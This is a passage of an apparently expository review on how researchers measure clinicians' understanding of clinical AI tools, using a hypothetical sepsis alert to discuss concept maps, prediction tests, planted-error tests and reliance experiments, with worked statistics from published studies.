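Scorers can agree very well about concept maps. Across the Stanford studies, the reliability between scorers averaged 0.96 for completeness. When the researchers drew two random samples of concepts from the same topic, average scores did not differ, but students' rankings shifted, with some doing better on one sample and some on the other. This shift would matter less to a hospital comparing two wards than to a hospital deciding whether a particular nurse understands an alert.

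McClure and colleagues found much lower agreement. Twelve graduate students, working in pairs, scored the same 63 maps by six methods after reading only written instructions. The estimated reliability of a single scorer ranged from 0.23 to 0.76. It was highest when scorers rated each proposition from zero to three and lowest when they counted levels of hierarchy and cross-links, with a reference map in both cases.

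The reference map raised the reliability of the proposition method from 0.51 to 0.76 but lowered that of the other two methods. The reliability of a single overall mark out of ten, for example, fell from 0.67 to 0.36. McClure and colleagues suggest that scorers who already had to judge a whole drawing at once could not also keep a second drawing in mind. Each method had only two scorers, so some of the differences may be due to the scorers rather than the methods. Scoring propositions one at a time is still the safest course, and it took under four minutes a map.

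### The Dresden study

Good agreement between scorers doesn't show that a map measures understanding. In *Validity of Concept Mapping for Assessing Mental Models of System Functioning*, Schmidt, Rix and colleagues (2024) studied apprentice vehicle mechanics to test whether maps do measure it. They recruited 81 apprentices at three German vocational schools and analysed maps from 58 of them, 19 in their second year of training and 39 in their third. Most of those excluded had mapped a different complex system.

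Each apprentice drew maps of a bicycle, a traffic system and the system that controls fuel temperature in a vehicle. Everyone could be expected to understand the first two, but only the third-year apprentices had covered fuel temperature control in class. If the maps measured understanding, the groups' maps should differ only for that system.

Schmidt and colleagues supplied the concepts and let the apprentices write their own labels. Three short videos taught the apprentices to arrange each map in levels, with the system's goal at the top, its functions below and its parts and their properties at the bottom. Reading down such a map shows how the system achieves something, and reading up shows why a part is there. For example, a chain helps to transmit motion, which turns the wheel.

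The researchers scored content and structure separately. For content, they divided the number of correct statements about how the system works, including any not in the reference map, by the number of propositions in the reference map. For structure, they calculated the Jaccard index between the apprentice's links and the reference links.

| | Second-years | Third-years |
|---|---|---|
| Content, familiar systems | 0.72 | 0.61 |
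| Content, fuel temperature control | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Structure, familiar systems | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Structure, fuel temperature control | 0.16 | 0.14 |

The content scores were much as expected. The second-years did far worse on fuel temperature control than on the familiar systems, while the third-years did about equally well on both. The structure scores fell just as steeply on fuel temperature control in both groups, so they did not show that the third-years had learned anything.

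The group difference in content is probably real, but the table makes it look larger than it was. The second-years went first and were scored against a reference map of 31 propositions for fuel temperature control. The researchers then revised the map to 27 propositions for the third-years, which made a high score easier to reach. The second-years drew 11.3 correct propositions on average and the third-years 15.4. Dividing both by 27 gives 0.42 and 0.57. One researcher did the coding and discussed doubtful cases with the others, so agreement between independent coders was not measured. All the second-years came from one school and the third-years from the other two, so teaching or ability may also have contributed to the difference.

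When Schmidt and colleagues counted a proposition as correct only if its arrow pointed the right way, the third-years also did worse on fuel temperature control than on the familiar systems (0.48 against 0.62). Some had apparently linked the right concepts but misunderstood the direction of the relationship, or had drawn the arrows carelessly.

Two vehicle fault-finding experts who had helped build the reference map for fuel temperature control offered a likely reason for the poor structure scores. They would instead have organised the map around the physical connections between the parts. A mechanic who thinks that way has to translate her knowledge into the required levels, so her score depends on how well she translates. Similarly, in a hospital, an engineer might organise a map of the sepsis alert around the model and its inputs, while a nurse might organise hers around kinds of patient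 and what she does when the alert fires. A low structural match between their maps would not show that the nurse understands the alert badly.

Schmidt and colleagues did not test whether apprentices with better maps were better at solving problems in the system, and someone who draws a good diagram does not necessarily make good predictions.

### Comparing maps with interviews

If a map and an interview capture the same mental model, the beliefs a person states in the interview should also appear in the map. Van den Broek and colleagues tested this with people who fish for Nile perch on the Tanzanian shore of Lake Victoria, most of whom had only primary education. They used M-Tool, tablet software with pictures and recorded instructions. Participants chose which of 15 possible causes affect the perch stock, then connected them with arrows of three thicknesses. The causes came from earlier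 interviews with 67 people who had a stake in the fishery.

In the first study, 30 men answered interview questions about the perch stock and then drew a map. They named an average of 3.7 causes in the interviews and 8.9 in the maps, with about the same number of connections per cause. The men's maps included 78% of the causes and 55% of the connections from their own interviews. Van den Broek and colleagues take this as evidence that both methods measure the same underlying model.

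Chance could account for much of the figure for causes. The men used about 59% of the available pictures, so picking them at random would have reproduced about 59% of the causes from the interviews. Common knowledge could account for some of the rest. If nearly everyone on the lake blames illegal fishing, one man's interview will partly match his neighbour's map too. Comparing each interview with other people's maps would show how much of the agreement is specific to each man. But the interviews were hard to code, and two coders agreed on only 73% of their decisions, which probably made the match look worse than it was.

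In the second study, 185 other people from the fishery used M-Tool without an interview. Those with secondary education or more had 1.35 times the odds of including any given cause, and about 8% more connections per cause. Earlier research had linked education to more complex mental models, so van den Broek and colleagues take this result as support for the tool. But more educated people may also be more comfortable with an unfamiliar task on a tablet. Nor does a complex map have to be accurate, since a clinician who understands a sepsis alert poorly might connect every item in a patient's record to it. Nobody could score the fishery maps for accuracy, because the reasons for the decline in perch are still unclear.

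### Does drawing create the model?

The maps contained more than twice as many causes as the interviews, but the men may not have held all those beliefs beforehand. Van den Broek and colleagues accept that some of the men may have "constructed the mental model on the spot" or felt obliged to use the pictures. One participant said the task had made him aware of how many things influence the perch.

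There are less worrying explanations. Mapping took 23 minutes on average and the interviews less than nine, so people had more time to remember things while mapping. With pictures, they also don't have to keep a whole system in mind while they talk. Van den Broek and colleagues suggest too that the interview may have started the men thinking, giving them more ideas for the map. The second study counts against that explanation, because people who had no interview used even more of the pictures, 11 out of 15 on average.

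The supplied pictures seem a more likely cause. Van den Broek and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which participants came up with their own concepts in both an interview and a diagram, and the two were equally complex. If that holds for clinicians, a map with supplied boxes will tend to overstate what they think of without prompting. A nurse who sees a box labeled "antibiotic order" and links it to the risk score may have already known the link, or she may have just worked it out because of the box, which she wouldn't have on the ward.

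Repeating the task can answer part of the objection. If a nurse draws a very different map two weeks later, with no new training or experience of the alert in between, at least one of the maps probably didn't express a settled belief. A similar map is harder to interpret, because she may have held the beliefs all along, remembered what she drew, or made the same guesses when given the same boxes. Van den Broek and colleagues propose repeated testing but did not do it, and Ruiz-Primo lists the stability of map scores as an open question.

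A comparison group would help. If nurses drawing their second map include more correct links than similar nurses drawing their first on the same day, the earlier session probably taught them something. If the two groups do equally well, drawing the first map had no detectable lasting effect, but both groups may still be inventing links as they draw.

The researcher can separate recall from prompting within one session by having the nurse draw first in blue on a blank sheet, then add to her map in red after receiving the supplied boxes. If she links antibiotic orders to the risk score in blue, she could make the connection without a hint, although she may have worked it out while drawing. If the link is red, the researcher knows only that she could make the connection after being prompted to consider antibiotics.

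## Prediction and error-finding tests

In a prediction test, a nurse might predict whether each patient will set off a sepsis alert before she sees its output. She may be unable to do this even if she can draw an arrow from antibiotic orders to the risk score on a diagram. The researcher compares her predictions with the alert's output for the same records, so no one has to code a transcript or agree on an expert map. But a high score doesn't necessarily mean she understands the alert, because a clinician can predict a good tool fairly well without knowing anything about it.

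### How the test works

A prediction test often begins with a learning phase, in which participants study past cases along with the tool's output and sometimes an explanation of it. In the test phase, they predict the output for each new case, say how confident they are and give a reason. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes a test that used 20 new cases and withheld the AI's decision, which would have given participants the answer.

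An explanation can give the answer away too. If the screen shows that a high lactate raised the score to 82, and the alert fires at 60, the clinician already knows that it will fire. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided this by never explaining the cases that participants had to predict. Undergraduates studied 16 examples of a model's output and predicted its output for 16 or 32 new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other estimated whether people earned more than $50,000 a year.

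Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation. One, which estimates how much each feature contributed to an output, raised people's accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points from a baseline of 71%. Another, which compares a case with typical ones, helped people predict the effect of changes to a case. These were the only two statistically significant gains in 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. All participants also saw the examples again before the second test, which may itself have helped.

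A hospital that wants to know what its staff have learned on the ward should leave out the learning phase, which would teach them about the alert before the test. It should also withhold the answers until the end, so that staff don't use what they learn from early cases to answer later ones.

A clinician's confidence in a prediction helps to distinguish a false belief from a gap in knowledge. Suppose one doctor gives a 95% chance that the alert will fire for a chemotherapy patient who has sepsis without a fever, and another gives 55%. The alert stays silent. Both doctors predicted wrongly, but the first has a Brier score of 0.90 and the second 0.30. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the alert fires, 0 if it doesn't). The second doctor is probably more likely to check such a patient herself.

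The reason matters because a prediction can be right by accident. A third doctor might correctly predict that the system won't alert for this patient because she thinks he doesn't have sepsis.

### Changing one fact

In the counterfactual form of the test, the participant sees a case and the model's output, then predicts what the output would be if one fact were different. Suppose the alert has fired for a woman with pneumonia, a fever and a high lactate. The researcher asks, "What if her lactate were normal?", and finds the right answer by changing that value in her record and running the model again.

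A doctor could answer this question from medical knowledge, because a normal lactate also makes severe sepsis less likely. "What if nobody had ordered antibiotics?" is a better question, because the woman would be just as ill but her score would be lower. Another good question is "What if she were on chemotherapy?" She would be at greater risk from an infection, but her score would stay the same if nothing else in her record changed. The researcher should ask whether the score would rise, fall or stay the same, as well as whether the alert would fire, since a lower score may still be above the threshold.

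When a clinician wrongly predicts the answer of a tool based on a language model, the tool's explanation may be at fault. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, asked GPT-4 whether it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca. It said yes, explaining that people in Muslim-majority countries don't commonly eat pork, but then said that pork belly was not hard to find in the city. Across many such questions with two possible answers, people's inferences from the explanations matched the models' answers only about 80% of the time. The models are old, but a clinician who fails such a question today may still have reasoned correctly from a misleading explanation.

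### What 16 out of 20 means

Suppose a doctor predicts the sepsis alert for 20 patients, 10 of whom trigger it.

| | Alert fires | Alert stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor predicts that it will fire | 10 | 4 |
| Doctor predicts that it will stay silent | 0 | 6 |

She is right for 16 of the 20, or 80%, which is only an estimate of her accuracy on similar cases. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. A doctor whose true accuracy was at the lower limit would get 16 or more right only 2.5% of the time, and one at the upper limit would get 16 or fewer right only 2.5% of the time. The result is compatible with a doctor who does little better than a coin toss and with one who is nearly always right.

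Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement here, as it does for coders. The doctor predicts an alert for 70% of the patients and the alert fires for 50%, so by chance they would agree on 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.5 of the patients. With observed agreement of 0.8, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which many researchers would call moderate to good agreement.

Suppose the four patients she got wrong are the only immunosuppressed patients in the set. All four have sepsis without a fever, and she expected the alert to catch them. She was right about the other 16 patients but missed the failure that matters most. Another doctor could also score 80% by making four unrelated mistakes, and neither the percentage nor kappa would distinguish the two doctors.

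The researcher can avoid this by listing the kinds of patient that matter before choosing cases, including enough cases of each kind, and reporting a separate score for each. Four cases of a kind are too few, because someone who guessed would get all four wrong one time in 16, and the exact 95% confidence interval for 0 correct out of 4 extends to 60%. For 0 out of 10, it extends to only 31%.

A small random sample of the ward's patients will often include none of these cases. If one patient in 50 has a weakened immune system and sepsis without a fever, a random set of 20 will contain no such patient about two times in three. Deliberately including ten of them makes such patients far more common in the set than on the ward, so the overall percentage doesn't estimate how often the doctor would predict the alert correctly on an ordinary shift. That is another reason to report the separate scores.

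### Predicting the tool by diagnosing the patient

A doctor who knows nothing about the alert could get the same 80%. Suppose she decides whether each patient has sepsis and predicts that the alert will agree. If her diagnoses are all correct and the alert is wrong only about the four immunosuppressed patients, she will get 16 out of 20.

Kappa doesn't protect against this, because it corrects for random guessing and she isn't guessing. The fairer baseline is the score from using diagnosis alone, which here is 80%. Putting that in the formula in place of chance agreement gives (0.8 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8), or zero.

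The problem grows with the quality of the tool. If a doctor diagnoses correctly with probability *d*, the tool is right with probability *t*, and their errors are unrelated, her diagnosis will match the tool's output with probability

*dt* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *t*)

A doctor asked to predict a tool's yes-or-no answers can often match them by giving their own answers. If the doctor and the tool are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, their answers will match in 82% of cases. If the tool is right in exactly half of the test cases, the expected match rate is 50%, however good the doctor is. Hase and Bansal balanced their cases this way so that nobody could succeed by guessing the true answer. The balance is imperfect if the same patients are difficult for both doctor and tool, because shared errors also count as matches.

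People predict an AI's answer by assuming it will match their own. In an experiment reported in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021), members of the public predicted which of two labels, such as "barn" or "flagpole", an image classifier would choose. Someone who always knew the true label and expected the classifier to choose it would have predicted all of its correct choices and none of its mistakes.

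| | No explanation | Examples and image maps |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions right when the classifier was right | 85% | 79% |
| Predictions right when the classifier was wrong | 33% | 44% |
| Predictions right overall | 50% | 55% |

The explanations helped people predict the classifier's mistakes but made them slightly worse at predicting its correct choices. The overall score rose because the test contained twice as many mistakes as correct choices. If the classifier had been right nine times out of ten, the same rates would have meant that people predicted about 80% of its choices correctly without explanations and 75% with them, and the explanations would have seemed harmful. Yang and colleagues also found that people projected their own answers more strongly onto the classifier when they knew the categories well. Experienced clinicians may be especially prone to this with diseases they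 know.

To separate knowledge of the tool from knowledge of the patient, the test needs patients for whom the tool and sound clinical judgement disagree.

| Patient | Sound diagnosis | Alert | Prediction from diagnosis alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia with fever and high lactate | Sepsis | Fires | Right |
| Broken hip, no infection | No sepsis | Silent | Right |
| Chemotherapy, sepsis without fever | Sepsis | Silent | Wrong |
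| Bowel surgery, routine antibiotics, no infection | No sepsis | Fires | Wrong |

With five patients of each kind, a perfect diagnostician who knew nothing about the alert would score 10 out of 20, and a doctor who knew about the immune system and the antibiotic orders could score 20. False alarms and silent failures also need separate scores, since false alarms are easier to notice on the ward.

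Real diagnoses are sometimes wrong, so the researcher should also ask each doctor for her own diagnosis before she predicts the output. If she correctly predicts the alert even when it differs from her diagnosis, she is using some knowledge of the alert. Doctors who have never used the tool can take the same test to show how accurately they can predict the output from general medical knowledge alone.

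### Radiologists predicting an AI

Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, gave a test of this kind to seven trainee radiologists and a medical student. The AI checked X-rays for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). For each of eight X-rays, participants made their own diagnosis, saw four other X-rays with their true diagnoses and the AI's results, and then predicted the AI's result for the original X-ray. The AI was right about four of the eight.

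A perfect diagnostician who expected the AI to agree with her would have scored four. The participants averaged six, with scores from five to seven. Their predictions also tracked the AI's results after Folke and colleagues controlled for the participants' own diagnoses. The evidence was less clear for X-rays on which participants themselves thought a pneumothorax very unlikely. On these, their predictions were about 12 points higher on a 100-point scale when the AI had found one, but the 95% interval ran from −2 to 27.

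One part of the display may explain much of the score. Before predicting, participants saw a map of the AI's estimated probability that each pixel was part of a pneumothorax. Roughly speaking, the AI reported a pneumothorax when enough of these probabilities were high, so a participant could have predicted a positive result whenever she saw a large bright patch. This rule would be a correct belief about the AI, but it wouldn't help her identify which patients the AI gets wrong, and she couldn't use it without the map.

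The study had no comparison group without explanations, and participants learned after each prediction whether they had been right. Eight X-rays are also too few to judge one radiologist, since the exact 95% confidence interval for six correct predictions out of eight runs from 35% to 97%.

Some clinical tools don't give users enough information to predict their output. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* examines CORONET, a tool that shows clinicians how much each finding, such as the albumin level, contributed to a recommendation such as admission. According to the article, this display does not let users simulate the model. A low score on a prediction test for such a tool would partly reflect information missing from the display.

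### Degrees of error

Andrew Anderson, Jonathan Dodge and colleagues ran an early controlled prediction study with 124 people who were not studying computer science (*Mental models of mere mortals with explanations of reinforcement learning*, 2020). *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. Participants watched an AI agent make 14 decisions in a simple tank game. Before each decision, they predicted which of four areas the agent would attack and gave their reasons. They then saw what it did, and three of the four groups also saw explanations, as bar charts, image maps or both.

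Koujalgi and colleagues cite this study among several that had problems because they marked predictions only as right or wrong. Some questions are so easy or so hard that nearly everyone gets the same mark, so they can't show a difference between groups. The problem worsens as the number of possible answers grows. When 86 people made four predictions of an agent's next move on a board of 36 squares, the numbers who got each one right were 10, 3, 3 and 80.

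Koujalgi and colleagues propose giving partial credit according to how good the agent itself considers each option. If *V*(*a*) is the value it assigns to the move it chose, and *V*(*a*<sub>i</sub>) the value it assigns to the move that participant *i* predicted, then

loss in value = *V*(*a*) − *V*(*a*<sub>i</sub>)

A participant who picks a move that the agent rates almost as highly as its own choice loses very little. A simpler version uses only the rank order of the moves and converts it to school grades. With grades, however, the second and third predictions went from almost all wrong to almost all top marks, so they were no more useful for comparing groups. Only the first prediction gave a good spread of grades, and it produced the study's only statistically significant difference.

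Hamid, Dodge and colleagues (2025), in *Loss in Value*, had more success with the finer measure. They compared two versions of an explanation with 69 participants and 17 predictions. Right-or-wrong marking showed a difference on one prediction, while loss in value showed differences on six. On three of these, the newer version made people's predictions worse. It listed the agent's five best options from the previous move, and people kept choosing from that list after changes in the game had made it useless. Hamid and colleagues identified the six differences by looking at their graphs, which is a looser standard than testing each one statistically.

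The sepsis alert has only two outputs, but its risk score allows a similar measure of how far off a prediction was. If the alert fires at 60, a doctor who wrongly predicts no alert is off by 2 points for a patient who scores 62 and by 35 for one who scores 95. This measure is useful for detecting whether training has improved predictions, but it is less suitable for judging safety. A septic patient who scores 58 gets no alert, and a doctor who expected one has made a dangerous mistake even though she was off by only 2 points.

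### Mixing kinds of question

Some questionnaires combine prediction questions with other kinds. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, built one for a dashboard that shows whether a job-matching algorithm treats groups of people fairly. It has nine items worth 12.5 points in total, of which 16% are for facts, 36% for predictions and 48% for written explanations. Multiple-choice questions have at least four options and an "I don't know" option to discourage guessing. Two researchers independently scored a tenth of the written answers, and their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.73. One of them scored the rest.

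The 35 personnel staff and 35 job seekers who took the test had a median score of 40% before using the dashboard for three tasks and 43% afterwards. Most still identified the most disadvantaged group correctly, so they could find the right answer on the screen without understanding the measures behind it. None were clinicians, but it would be easy to write a version for a sepsis alert, with questions about which items the alert uses, whether it will fire for a given patient, and why it often comes late.

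The mixture gives more information than predictions alone if readers look at the component scores as well as the total, because with these weights a participant could score 64% without making any correct predictions.

### Finding planted errors

In an error-finding test, the researcher puts deliberate mistakes into some of a tool's explanations and asks participants to find them. The sound explanations are as important as the faulty ones, because a nurse who objects to everything will catch every mistake. To account for this, the researcher subtracts the share of sound explanations the nurse rejects from the share of faulty ones she catches. A nurse who catches eight of ten faulty explanations and rejects two of ten sound ones scores 0.6, while one who rejects all 20 scores zero.

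An error-finding test measures a nurse's mental model of an alert only if she needs that model to find the mistake. If an explanation lists a patient's lactate as 6.1 when the chart has 1.6, a careful nurse can catch the mistake without knowing anything about the alert. To catch a false claim that low blood pressure raised the score, she has to know that blood pressure isn't one of the inputs. To catch a false claim that the antibiotic order lowered the score, she has to know whether that input raises or lowers it.

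*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which people often missed errors in an AI's explanations. Online participants looked at photographs of meals and at explanations from a simulated AI that judged whether the food was high in fat. The explanations were either similar photographs or lists of the ingredients that the AI had recognised. Some were wrong, such as a list that included avocados and bacon for a plate of apples and beets. Participants accepted about half of the wrong explanations as appropriate (47% of the photographs and 50% of the lists). Anyone could see these mistakes by looking at the plate, so the figures reflect attention more than knowledge of the AI. Clinicians might do better with material they know, or worse on a busy night.

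### From the test to real decisions

Buçinca and colleagues designed the experiment mainly to find out whether prediction tests forecast how people decide with an AI's help. In the prediction task, 183 people saw each meal's true fat content and the AI's explanation, and predicted the AI's answer. Their predictions were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation. The AI was correct on three-quarters of the meals, so someone who ignored the explanations and always predicted the true answer would have scored about 75%.

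In a second task, other participants judged the fat content themselves after seeing the AI's recommendation and explanation. When the AI was wrong, they reached the right answer 63% of the time with the photographs but 48% with the ingredient lists. The prediction test had shown no difference between the two, even for the AI's errors. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

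They suggest that a prediction test forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone with a decision to make can ignore it. In a small follow-up, 11 people made the decisions while thinking aloud, and their preferences resembled those in the prediction task, perhaps because talking made them more attentive. The decisions were about meals rather than medicine, and the participants had little at stake. But the same difference between predicting and deciding could easily occur on a ward. A doctor who correctly predicts, in a quiet room, that the alert will miss a chemotherapy patient may not think of it on a night shift when no alert has fired.

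A good score therefore doesn't guarantee good decisions. A poor score is more informative, at least when the cases are well chosen, because a doctor who can't say when the alert will fail, even when asked directly, is unlikely to allow for its failures unprompted. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* treats the ability to predict an AI's decisions as a minimal requirement.

### Language models as stand-ins

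Clinicians' time is expensive, and some researchers now have a language model make the predictions instead. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) gave language models the same phases as a human participant: a description of the task, examples of another model's output, and then new cases. They ran 24,560 versions of the experiment with one language model for about seven dollars. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a stand-in for people and found that, on factual questions, its inferences agreed with people's about as well as people agreed with one another (kappas of 0.49 and 0.50).

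That is respectable as a substitute for the average participant in that study, who had passed an exam in judging what an explanation logically implies. It does not show what a particular nurse believes. She may wrongly think that the alert allows for a weak immune system because a colleague told her so, and a language model without that information has no way of reproducing her mistake. Poché and colleagues say that such models do not replace studies with real people.

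An algorithm that stands in for a human reader tests whether an explanation contains enough information to work out the model's output, given unlimited effort. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), an algorithm trained on more than a thousand examples predicted a model's output almost perfectly from one common kind of explanation, in which the contributions of all the features add up to the output. A nurse who glances at only the two longest bars on a chart of these contributions doesn't add them all up.

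A language model can still help build the test. If it answers correctly for 16 of 20 cases using the patients' records and no information about the alert, a good doctor could probably do the same by diagnosing the patients, and the researcher needs different cases.

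## Reliance experiments and records of use

Good predictions don't guarantee good decisions, so some researchers watch what clinicians do with a tool's advice. Appropriate reliance means accepting the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, and it matters more to patients than a good test score. But it is indirect evidence of a mental model, because a clinician can handle advice well or badly for reasons unrelated to her beliefs about the tool.

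### Vignettes with wrong advice

In a vignette experiment, clinicians read descriptions of patients, see a tool's advice and decide on a diagnosis or treatment. Some of the advice has to be wrong, because otherwise a participant who accepts all of it looks like an ideal user. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes a study that used only correct advice to keep the survey short, and acknowledges this as a limitation.

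An experiment can use the tool's own errors as the wrong advice. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, 22 physicians diagnosed 16 patients from their histories and vital signs, and half of the physicians also saw an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses. The list included the correct diagnosis for eight patients and left it out for the other eight. The physicians without the list provided a baseline for unaided performance.

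Other researchers plant the errors themselves, which lets them choose how many to include and how dangerous they are. But even someone who knows a tool well can't predict where a researcher has planted an error. Resisting a planted error takes medical knowledge and attention, so researchers learn little from it about how the clinician understands the real tool.

A researcher can also change the explanation while keeping the advice the same. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, clinicians chose insulin doses without AI, then with an AI's suggested dose, and finally with that dose and an explanation. For ten cases, the researchers shuffled the reasons in the explanation without telling the clinicians. If a clinician chooses the same dose whether the reasons are sound or shuffled, she probably isn't using them.

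### Judging before and after

In the judge-before-and-after design, the clinician gives an answer, sees the advice and answers again. For numerical judgements, researchers can calculate how far she moved:

weight of advice = (second answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a doctor puts the chance of sepsis at 30%, the tool puts it at 80%, and she then moves to 50%, the weight she gives the advice is 20/50, or 0.4. This figure becomes erratic when her first answer is close to the advice, and it is undefined when the two are the same.

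For diagnoses, researchers measure reliance by counting how often clinicians switch to the AI's answer. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They switched to the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these, and 379 of the switches led to a correct answer. Professors rejected the AI's diagnosis in 34% of disagreements, compared with 16% for senior residents. However, the professors were right in only 11 of the 26 cases where they rejected it, and the residents in 14 of 30. The professors' higher rejection rate therefore doesn't show that they were better at recognizing when the AI was wrong.

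Clinicians also abandoned a correct first diagnosis 46 times. In 33 of these cases, the AI had agreed with the first diagnosis. Researchers who recorded only the clinicians' answers could have mistaken all 46 for excessive reliance on the AI.

Asking people for their own answer before showing them the advice may change how they respond to it. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. On a ward the advice often comes first, so a before-and-after study may underestimate how much clinicians defer there.

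### Two clinicians and 80 recommendations

Suppose two clinicians each receive 80 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 20 are wrong.

| | Clinician A | Clinician B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 12 of 20 (60%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Right recommendations overridden | 6 of 60 (10%) | 18 of 60 (30%) |
| Difference between the two rates | 0.50 | 0 |
| Correct final decisions | 66 of 80 | 48 of 80 |

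Clinician B is no more likely to override wrong advice than right advice, and she would have made 60 correct decisions instead of 48 if she had accepted all of it. A hospital that counted only overrides might still think her the more careful of the two, because she overrides 24 times and the other clinician 18.

The difference between the rates is a useful summary, but researchers should also report both rates. A clinician who overrode all 20 wrong recommendations and 30 of the right ones would also score 0.50, despite rejecting a great deal of good advice. The estimates are also rough with only 20 wrong recommendations. The exact 95% confidence interval for A's 12 out of 20 runs from 36% to 81%.

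### Medical knowledge or knowledge of the tool

Clinician A could have produced her figures without looking at the advice. Her decisions would have been the same if she had diagnosed each patient on her own and been right about 12 of the 20 patients the tool misdiagnosed and 54 of the 60 it diagnosed correctly.

A mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, shows how much medical knowledge can help when a system's suggestion is wrong. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers rated 20% of the mammograms correctly and the most experienced 46%. When it was correct, readers at every level of experience rated about 80% correctly.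 Because the product did not exist, none of them had used it before, so the experienced readers' advantage almost certainly came from knowing more about mammograms.

To detect a belief about the tool, the researcher can concentrate the tool's errors in a known weak spot. Suppose that all 20 wrong recommendations A received were false sepsis alerts after surgery, ten for patients on routine antibiotics and ten for patients with matching clinical findings but no antibiotics. If A overrode six alerts in each group, medical knowledge is enough to explain her decisions. If she instead overrode nine in the antibiotic group and three in the other, for the same total of 12, she seems to know that antibiotic orders set off false alarms.

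She might also worry less about infection in a patient who is already on antibiotics. Doctors who never see the alert should therefore judge the same patients. If they treat both groups equally often, A's uneven pattern probably reflects a belief about the alert.

The researcher can also give doctors the belief being studied. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes telling users how an AI performs on particular subgroups. If a researcher told a random half of the doctors about the antibiotic orders, and only that half began to override those alerts, the information must have caused the change.

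### Learning an error boundary

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) removed expert knowledge from the problem. Online workers played a game in which objects passed along an assembly line and an AI called Marvin recommended whether to label each one defective. They could accept the recommendation or press a button that gave the right answer. The rule for defects was random, so workers could do well only by learning when Marvin failed.

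Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. If Marvin is right with probability *p*, accepting pays on average when

4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) > 0

This means that workers should accept only when Marvin is right more than 80% of the time.

Workers improved with practice. One, whose Marvin failed on small circles, first learned to override it for small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and eventually worked out that colour didn't matter. Bansal and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring quarter of workers as likely spam, which may also have removed honest workers who never learned the boundary.

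People and AI together scored higher when the boundary was simpler, with Marvin failing on one combination of features, such as red squares, rather than two, such as red squares or small circles. Scores generally fell as the objects gained visible features, since there were more possible patterns to consider. But adding a condition to a single combination raised scores, which Bansal and colleagues attribute to the errors becoming more specific.

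The consistency of Marvin's errors also mattered. When Marvin failed on 85% or 70% of the objects in the weak spot, but on none outside it, workers still improved over time. When it failed on 85% of the objects inside and 15% of those outside, the share of workers who chose the best action stayed close to half. The payoffs may have exaggerated this result. Accepting Marvin's recommendations outside the weak spot would have earned an average of only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, so workers had little reason to learn when to trust it.

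Bansal and colleagues recommend building tools with simple, consistent error boundaries, even if this makes them slightly less accurate. There is still little direct evidence for this in medicine. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few studies have compared different patterns of AI error.

The sepsis alert's main weakness, immunosuppressed patients without a fever, is about as simple to describe as small circles. But the alert may catch some of these patients because their lactate is high, which makes the boundary less clear. Marvin's users also learned the outcome after every decision, whereas a doctor may never hear what happened to a patient she sent to another ward.

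Immediate feedback may not be enough either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 physicians decided whether to give a drug to each of 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to the drug and half less sensitive. The labels were uninformative, because in both groups 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. The physicians saw each patient's outcome immediately, yet they treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. On average, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the "highly sensitive" group and 51 for the other, although the correct answer for both was 50.

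Relying on the labels limited what the physicians could learn. On average, they left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients would do without the drug. Similarly, a doctor who treats every patient flagged by the sepsis alert won't find out how many would have recovered without treatment.

In a second experiment, 118 other physicians used a drug that had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still rated its effectiveness at 68 for one group and 47 for the other. They had no relevant medical knowledge to draw on in either experiment, and Vinas and colleagues accept that the physicians probably assumed somebody had validated the AI. A warning that the AI was experimental might have made them attend more closely to the outcomes.

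### Trials with faulty advice

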